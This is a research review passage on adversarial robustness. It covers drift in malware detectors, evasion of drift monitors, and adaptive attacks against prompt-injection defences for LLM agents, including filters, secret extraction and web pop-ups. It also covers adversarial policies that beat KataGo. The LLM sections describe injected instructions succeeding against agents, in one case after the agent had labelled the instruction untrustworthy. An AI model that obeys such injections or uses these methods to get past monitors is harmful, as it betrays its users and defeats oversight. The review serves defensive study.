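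Ordinary failures can also recur, as when low winter sun blinds a camera every afternoon, but nobody can cause them at will. The applicant with the hidden debt is an intermediate case. One person may take out only one loan, but an adviser who sells the trick can repeat the error until the lender changes the model.

Liang also asks whether an attacker's inputs help the defender train the next model. In his analysis of regression, where the model predicts a number, the attacker's inputs quickly become the most informative examples the defender could have chosen. In classification, they move towards examples that teach the next model as little as possible. These results are for idealised linear models in which the correct answers stay fixed, so they may not hold for a real detector. But they suggest that retraining on collected attacks won't necessarily bring steady progress.

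### Malware tests in order of time

Many malware researchers used to shuffle apps from several years, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. This lets the classifier learn from malware that didn't yet exist when some of the test apps appeared. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so random shuffling usually puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets.

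*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much randomly mixing apps from different years across training and test sets inflates malware detectors' scores. It used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The scores are F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Two published classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 with random mixing, but 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

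A high share of malware in the data can hide this decline. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the same classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 even in the correct time order, but a program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test set. Another mistake is to take harmless apps and malware from different periods, because the classifier can then learn to recognise the period rather than the malware.

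Retraining helps only partly. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of earlier work, reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android apps, finds that long-term changes in malware also challenge methods designed to adapt.

Testing in time order is better than mixing samples randomly, but it still doesn't measure performance under attack. Malware writers in 2015 were presumably trying to evade the scanners in use then, not two research classifiers. The score of 0.58 therefore reflects some adaptation to other detectors, but probably none to the one under test.

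### The 2026 Android study

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) adds deliberate perturbation to this kind of test. The study uses KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. One part was recorded on real phones (36,755 harmless and 41,382 malicious apps) and the other on a phone emulator (35,246 harmless and 28,745 malicious). Each app has 166 static features, which list the permissions and similar declarations in its package, and 288 dynamic features, which count the requests it makes to the operating system while running.

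The researchers sorted the apps by the year of their last update, then trained and tested seven types of classifier in three ways. In the same-year test, the training and test apps came from the same year. In the cross-year test, they trained a classifier on apps from one year and tested it on apps from other years without updating it. In the expanding-window test, they trained it on all the data up to a given year and tested it on later apps.

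To separate the two kinds of change, they used apps from different years to measure drift and made the adversarial changes themselves. They scored each classifier on a year's apps as recorded (clean accuracy), and again after altering a few features to cause errors. They calculated these alterations on a simple stand-in model, without querying the classifier under test (a transfer attack). The table gives results for their main attack, which changed about five features per app on average. Attack success is the share of initially correct answers that the attack reversed.

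| Apps and features | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| | Expanding window | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| Real phone, static | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| | Expanding window | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Emulator, dynamic | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% |
| | Expanding window | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% |
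| Real phone, dynamic | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| | Expanding window | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both fell as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the decline in accuracy under attack was between 0.56 and 0.76. This is weaker evidence of a link between drift and vulnerability than it seems, because accuracy under attack also falls when the classifier simply gets worse at recognising newer apps. With dynamic features on the emulator, accuracy under attack was 18 points below the same-year level, but the attack reversed only 0.3% of correct answers, so nearly all of that loss must come from temporal change. Results for static features and early training years are better evidence, because accuracy under attack fell more steeply than clean accuracy. The study reports that this pattern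 did not hold for every attack and feature type.

The paper concludes that expanding-window retraining reduces attack success, but its averages show that retraining increases attack success in all four comparisons. With static features, retraining improved accuracy both with and without the attack, but the attack reversed a larger share of the correct answers. With dynamic features, retraining made accuracy without the attack much worse.

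A second attack had a success rate of zero, but only because most of its alterations disappeared when the researchers rounded the features to valid values. The paper rightly does not count this as robustness. Even the successful attack only changed lists of features and did not build working apps. Some of the malware in KronoDroid presumably changed over those twelve years to avoid detection, so the study separates the researchers' own perturbations from all other changes, not attackers' changes from ordinary ones.

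### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, following Android malware detectors over three years. Some received monthly updates based on 400 newly labelled apps, some had adversarial training, and some had both. The attacks modified malware so that a detector would classify it as harmless.

| Detector | F1 over three years (0–100) | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
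|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then updates that include attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

McFadden and colleagues call robustness to drift and robustness to adversarial change "largely orthogonal", and the results support this. Monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attacker. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the attacks tested but helped only slightly with newer apps. Ordinary updates then undid part of that protection, so a model that is hardened once and then retrained on fresh data may become more vulnerable again.

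The attacks in this comparison were fixed at the start and were not adapted to the updated detectors, so the result in the last row may not hold against an attacker who adapts. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against an attacker limited to half of the available modifications. The attack success rate was 8.7% under that limit and 91.3% when the attacker could use all of the modifications.

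In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found a similar gap on Windows. They attacked a detector designed to adapt to new malware using few labels. A white-box attack on its features always succeeded, and a black-box attack that modified real programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack reduced its success rate, to as low as 3.2% for the white-box attack and 5.1% for the black-box attack, but protection against one did not carry over to the other.

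*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), by contrast, argues that evading network intrusion detectors is impractical, especially when they keep retraining. This fits Goodfellow's argument for models that change faster than attackers can learn about them. But on Android, monthly updates lowered the success of a fixed black-box attack only from 93.9% to 88.5%, so retraining alone didn't make the attacker's knowledge outdated. Retraining may help more on networks, for instance if intruders find it harder to learn what the detector decided.

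Some remedies for drift also depend on gradual change. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, and cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. They acknowledge that this fails against completely new attacks. If an attacker got a prompt past the detector, the detector would also label that prompt harmless and then be retrained on that label, making it more likely to miss similar prompts.

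### How drift monitors miss attacks

Measuring accuracy continuously is the surest way to notice a decline, but it requires correct labels. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand. Many drift monitors therefore use only the inputs. They compare a recent window of data with a reference window and raise an alarm if a statistical test finds a difference too large to attribute to chance.

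Such a test is unlikely to detect a handful of attacks. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 inputs in a window come from an attacker. Those 10 inputs can change the share of inputs with any given feature by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a feature that half of all inputs have, random variation alone is typically about 0.5 points. The monitor could still detect a feature that never occurs in normal traffic, so the attacker has a reason to imitate normal traffic.

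*The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings* (Kaya, 2023) shows how well an attacker can disguise new data as old data. A monitor that had seen pictures of one Boeing model detected a switch to another model every time when given 100 pictures. Kaya then altered the new pictures so that the neural network behind the monitor would represent them like the old ones, and the monitor never detected the switch, even with 300 pictures. The alteration required access to that network, so the test represents a well-informed attacker.

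Some monitors track the classifier's uncertainty instead, because harmful changes are expected to produce more uncertain cases. Sethi and Kantardzic tested one on four simulated attacks, in which the attacker first probed the classifier and then discarded inputs it was likely to be uncertain about. The monitor missed all four attacks, even though hostile inputs made up half of the data. Overall accuracy was 68% to 75%, compared with 93% to 98% for a system that received every correct label. Their own method uses a hidden second classifier with different features and raises an alarm when the two disagree. It detected all four attacks and needed labels for at most 5% of the data. It works as long as the attacker cannot learn about the hidden classifier.

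The choice of windows creates blind spots of its own. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, consider data that alternate between two sources, $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_t=f(t)\,P+(1-f(t))\,Q$$

A monitor that compares two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$ provably raises no alarm, however much data it has, whenever $f(t)=f(t+l)$. The mix of data then changes constantly, but every window contains the same overall proportions. In simulations, a stream of this type evaded two of five window arrangements in at least 90% of runs, while the other three detected it. Combining monitors with different windows therefore helps. An attacker would need to know the window length and control much of the traffic to exploit this weakness.

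An alarm that triggers retraining can also help the attacker. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out that existing monitors measure the difference between two distributions without examining the new inputs themselves. An attacker can feed in false examples that keep the system from adapting to a real change or make it adapt in the wrong direction.

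### What old data leave out

Historical datasets depend on somebody having recognised the attacks. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on each file. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the remaining 13% or so. These rules are a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but malware that evaded every scanner is labelled harmless, and malware that only one to three scanners flagged is left out. The most successful attacks are therefore the most likely to be missing or mislabelled.

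Kaya used a rare dataset in which an antivirus company had recorded about a million runs of more than 25,000 programs on customers' computers, before it knew which programs were harmful. The data therefore include malware that had got past the defences of the time. Detectors trained on programs running in a sandbox, a controlled test environment, performed poorly on these recordings, without any attacker having to tailor malware to them. Kaya attributes the poor performance to differences in the programs and in how they behave on real computers.

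The date of a change is also weak evidence of its motive. If malware changes a month after a detector is updated, its developers may have been responding to the update, to a new version of Android or to another company's scanner. Direct evidence is scarce, but *Trident* (2026) cites an earlier finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner flags them. This adversarial adaptation happens before the finished program reaches any dataset.

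## Experiments that compare fixed attacks with adaptive ones

Old data rarely show what an attacker was responding to, so researchers can run the attacks themselves. They test a defence with attacks fixed in advance, test it again with attacks fitted to it, and compare the success rates. The difference, called the static-to-adaptive gap, measures what the static test missed.

Researchers usually try several attacks of each kind and compare the strongest. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be their set of fixed attacks, $\mathcal{A}$ their set of adaptive attacks, and $\mathrm{ASR}(f,a)$ the success rate of attack $a$ against the defended system $f$. The gap is then

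$$G(f)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{ASR}(f,a)-\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{ASR}(f,s)$$

The difference between the adaptive and fixed success rates (adaptive minus fixed) depends on the attacks as much as on the defence. Weak fixed attacks make it larger, and weak adaptive attacks make it smaller or negative. It is also small when the fixed attacks already succeed nearly every time. A fair comparison needs the same test cases for both rates, which takes a lot of work because adaptive attacks require a new search for every defence.

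### Why a search can fail against a weak defence

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers had argued that it would withstand a white-box attacker. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the defences completely and a seventh partly, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. Accuracy under attack was 9% or less for the six and 55% for the seventh.

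The original tests had missed this because of how such attacks search. As in the experiment with the two spheres, the attacker's program repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, which is called the gradient. The seven defences disrupted the gradient but did not remove the inputs that cause large errors. Some put the picture through an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Some altered the picture at random, so the gradient changed direction at every step. Others used such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attacks stalled, and the developers concluded that no input could raise the error further.

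Athalye and colleagues got the search working again with approximations, for example by averaging the slope over many random alterations. They also list signs that a search is stuck. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% in that test means the attack is broken. Two other signs are a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one and a search that misses mistakes random guessing finds.

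The other two defences both used adversarial training. Their classifiers kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, with different limits on how much the attack could change the input. Fitting an attack to a defence therefore doesn't always defeat it.

Searching for attacks is harder against language models because text consists of separate words, so there are no very small steps, and changing one word can alter the answer unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and criticises developers for nonetheless testing new defences with generic attacks of this kind, run on small budgets, or with lists of old jailbreaks. A defence can pass either test without being hard to beat.

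### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used four kinds of attack: following gradients, training an attacker model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success), having a language model propose variations and keeping the best, and asking people to try. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled.

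| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | no rate given; the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
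| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The clearest comparison is of two defences that only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some of the material it reads contains hidden instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Reminding the model of the user's task helps little when the injected task looks like a necessary part of it.

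Training on attacks had a similar weakness. MetaSecAlign's developers fine-tuned a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, and reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, which failed when developers computed the training attacks in advance and worked better when they searched for new ones throughout training.

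Filters are separate models that look for injected instructions. They did badly because many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The study included an online contest for human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which were built on AgentDojo and covered several models and defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The automated rates therefore understate what attackers can do. A typical participant may not have been better than the automated search, though, because the 100% combines the efforts of everyone in the contest.

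Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates are not comparable across defences. They tested each defence on benchmarks suited to it, and some defences address jailbreaks while others address injected instructions. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is safer than Circuit Breakers. The rates also reflect many attempts per case. The reinforcement-learning attack, for example, ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each case and scored each session by its best attempt.

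### Attackers with less knowledge and computing power

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. They therefore allowed the attacker ample computing power and exact knowledge of the defence, even though few real attackers may have either. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the system's design, so that a defence can't pass a test just because the attacker doesn't know how it works. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if current technology can't supply that much, which rules out a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

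This is a good answer for someone who wants to call a defence secure. It is less helpful to a company deciding how much to worry about ordinary criminals, which needs to know how far the success rate drops when the attacker is weaker. The MELON result gives some indication. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The automated search beat it 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with perfect knowledge, so secrecy gave only modest protection.

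Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a much weaker attacker. It doesn't know which defence is present, can't see the agent's reasoning, and learns only how many times each injection succeeded. In each of six rounds, a language model reads the scores of earlier attempts, guesses why some worked, and writes a new version. On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. Against two other filters, ProtectAI and DataFilter, the rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and from 12.6% to 33.4%, respectively.

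Giving the attacker more resources made little difference. Against PIGuard, its success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. When Ma and colleagues also gave it the filter's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the rate fell to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the attacker concentrating on getting past the filter and writing injections that the agent then ignored. The choice of agent mattered more. With PIGuard in place, the success rate was 4.6% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 8.2% on the more capable DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

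The objection is partly right, because the rates above 90% probably depend on well-equipped attackers, although differences in models and test cases make it hard to say how much. But PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed attacks overstated its protection even against attackers with few resources.

The experiment still makes one demanding assumption, that the attacker can keep trying against the live agent. Each of the six rounds tests an injection on every user request that leads the agent to read the same material. The banking tasks include 16 requests, so six rounds could take up to 96 runs. The attacker might not get that many if a failed attempt alerted someone.

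Ma and colleagues also found that the adaptive attack succeeded more often against PIGuard when the user's request left the choice of action to outside material, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. It succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything the agent should do. When the request is open-ended, an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction, because the agent is already looking for things to do. The difference is plausible but rests on only 24 open-ended cases.

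### How the choice of cases and fixed attacks changes the gap

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences and their own defence, RETA, against five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones, all black-box. The table shows the strongest attack of each kind against agents based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

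| Defence | Strongest fixed attack (420 cases) | Strongest adaptive attack (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The average success rate across the seven existing defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average increase was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

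These gaps are probably too large, because the two columns come from different cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. They did not report the fixed attacks' results on those 40. The first row gives a rough idea of the excess. With no defence, the rate still rose by 11 points, more than half the average gap for the defended agents. Some of the increase therefore comes from easier targets and from attacks that are stronger in general.

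That can't explain the results for the defences that looked best in the static test. With PIGuard, the attack success rate rose from 5.7% to 50.0%, four times the increase for the undefended agent. The average success rate across all six adaptive attacks was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence, so on these cases it gave no measurable protection. Someone relying on the static results would have ranked PIGuard well above Prompt Sandwiching, which did much better against adaptive attacks.

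MetaSecAlign's 25% is also far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The two teams used different cases, models and search budgets, so neither figure is a fixed property of the defence.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the fixed attack matters. It studies agents that browse websites for a user and meet a pop-up that looks ordinary but leads to a page the attacker controls. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types something into a fake sign-in form or grants a permission before the defence intervenes. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but can't see inside any model, and gets at most ten rounds of queries for each page.

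The adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only a screenshot and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. But most of the defences had already failed against the new fixed pop-ups, which succeeded on average about 78% of the time for the first type of agent and 81% for the second. Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all of an earlier benchmark's pop-ups, which stated their malicious purpose openly. For these defences, switching from one fixed attack to another revealed most of the weakness, and adaptation added at most a few percentage points to the success rate.

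SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, was the main exception. On agents with the list of page elements, it held the fixed attack to a 15.9% success rate, but the adaptive attack reached 80.6%. Nearly all of its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity rather than from recognising a malicious request, and plain borders in the test screenshots happened to push most attack pages past the alarm threshold. An attacker could remove most of the protection by changing the background.

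Zhang and colleagues also took pages that had worked on one model's agents and showed them to agents based on two other models, behind the same defences. Without further adjustment, the pages succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs. This weakens the argument from limited tries, because the attacker can practise on another model first.

Finally, they retrained one detector on their fixed attack pages. It then stopped all of those attacks, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. They did not run a new adaptive search against the retrained detector, so this result also covers only fixed attacks.

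### Defences that held up

RETA has the best result in He and colleagues' table. Before each action, the agent has to reason about whether the action follows from the user's request, instead of judging whether the outside text looks like an attack. An attacker can keep rewording an injection but can't change the request. He and colleagues also trained the agent on deliberately varied attacks, because an attacker model otherwise tends to repeat one trick that works.

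The evidence for RETA is still limited. Its 7.5% attack success rate comes from three successful attacks in 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. RETA's developers ran the tests themselves, as did the developers of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later attacked. In some of the cases where RETA still failed, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway.

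Other developers have stopped relying on the model to resist attacks. Their defences sit outside the model and restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use, and an ordinary program blocks any action that breaks them. CaMeL splits the work between two models. One writes a program from the user's request alone, and the other reads the outside material but can't use tools. CaMeL then checks where the inputs to each action came from. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as the account to pay, comes from outside material rather than from the user.

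In Ma and colleagues' test, these three defences held up best. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Rewording an injection shouldn't help at all against CaMeL and ROPE if their rules are correct, because they check where a value came from, not how the text reads. A fourth defence, DRIFT, also restricts actions but asks a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. The adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, but only from 2.6% to 6.4%.

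Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent separately, using a small open model and three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, the language model that writes and updates the rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack's lower success rate probably reflects a poor attack as well as a good defence. They suspect that wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. They tried one handmade attack on one weak model, and they work for a company building its own security products on this kind of defence. They describe the result as preliminary.

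Restricting an agent also stops it from doing some of its job, and a low attack success rate is less impressive when the agent can complete few tasks. In the same experiment, Progent cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered task completion by at most seven points on AgentDojo, but on a second, more open-ended benchmark, agents using it completed fewer than 7% of tasks. CaMeL caused the largest loss on four of the five models they tested on AgentDojo. Of the defences that were effective against the fixed attack on the second benchmark, only ROPE avoided a large loss.

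Simple checks can work well when the thing to protect is easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment in which an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets in their instructions. It launched more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checks each reply before the user sees it, was the only defence that held, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't support the bound of one leak in 5,000 that the $3/N$ rule would give, because the attacker chose each attack in light of earlier ones. Recognising a known secret is also far easier for a program than telling whether a payment is legitimate.

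Placing a defence outside the model does not guarantee that it works. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injected instructions, tests Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that issue commands to a computer's operating system. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate. With 200 cases per condition, the confidence interval overlapped with that of the undefended agent in nine of ten comparisons. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the two defences. One possible reason is that permission to run commands covers far more than permission to read a calendar, so a rule that lets the agent do its work also permits many actions that an attacker could use.

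## Repeated rounds of attack and repair

A developer whose defence fails against an adaptive attack can train the system on that attack and test it again. If every round removed some weaknesses and added none, enough rounds would produce a robust system. Whether this works in practice depends on how well each repair protects against attacks other than the one that prompted it.

A repair may block only the known attack, meaning the inputs or strategy the attacker has already used. It may instead block the whole class of attack, including variations nobody has tried yet. Or it may leave some attacks possible but make them too hard for a realistic attacker to find. Testers can tell these outcomes apart only if they search for new attacks on the repaired system and record how much effort the search took.

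### Why Go is a favourable test

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, which is called self-play.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why robustness should be easier in Go than elsewhere. Go programs play far better than people. The rules are fixed and an attacker can only make legal moves, which leaves few ways to attack. And since a Go program's opponents are always trying to beat it, learning to resist an attacker shouldn't conflict with learning to play well.

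Go also allows an exact definition of perfect robustness. Suppose the players draw colours at random and there are no ties, and let $W(a,f)$ be the chance that opponent $a$ beats program $f$. A perfect program would lose at most half its games to any opponent. A program's exploitability is how far its worst opponent exceeds that half:

$$E(f)=\max_a W(a,f)-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, because there are too many possible opponents. If an attacker wins 97% of games, exploitability is at least 0.47. Losing every game would not set an upper limit, because a different attacker might win.

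### The first attacks on KataGo

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an exploitability of zero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested how close real self-play comes by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

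The attacking program trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the network's parameters, so its access was between black-box and white-box.

The first attacker learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

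A new attacker trained against the patched program won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and none of these wins used the passing trick. The rule seems to have blocked the whole class of passing attacks, which was narrow enough to define exactly, but it left KataGo open to a different class of attack.

The second attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues put this at about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%. Despite its wins against KataGo, the attacker is weak by ordinary standards and loses to human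 amateurs.

The attacker wins by exploiting what researchers call the cyclic weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. A person would avoid this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

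People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the weakness, so years of ordinary games had not exposed it.

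In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same cyclic strategy.

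### Three ways to harden a Go program

Tseng and colleagues tested this kind of repair more thoroughly, along with two others. The table shows how often attackers won. The amount of training listed for each attacker includes the training of the earlier attackers it started from.

| Program | Wins by an older attacker | Wins by a newly trained attacker | New attacker's training cost, relative to the program's |
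|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | a few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The first two rows are official versions of KataGo, whose developers kept adding hand-made positions to its training. Against the December 2023 version, Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developers added examples of the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack, the gift attack's win rate fell to 0% and the cyclic attack's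 fell from 65% to 3%. Another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then, produced a cyclic attacker that won 75% of games against the repaired program. The experiment did not include new versions of the gift attack, so it shows only that the known version no longer works.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the repaired program. The program soon beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating all the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

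All nine attackers exploited a ring of stones, and the attacks differed mainly in the ring's size, its position, and the stones inside it. A person who knows how to beat one attacker almost certainly knows how to beat them all, but the program had to learn each variation separately. It also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With equal search, the starting version of KataGo won 66% of games against the hardened version.

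The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained on, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions too, so those three had probably done poorly because their training got stuck. If the experiment had ended after the eighth round, the program might have seemed close to robust.

The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker rarely beat it, but further training raised the attacker's win rate to 78%. That extra training alone took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer program. Tseng and colleagues concluded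 that the network type was not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore such positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more hopeful result for a network that mixes the two designs. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original cyclic attacker won 70% of games against a conventional network and 24% against the mixed one. But they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. Before it was retrained, the same attacker had won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer, so the result shows only that the mixed network resists the known attack better than the conventional one.

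### Whether attacks on Go programs became too expensive

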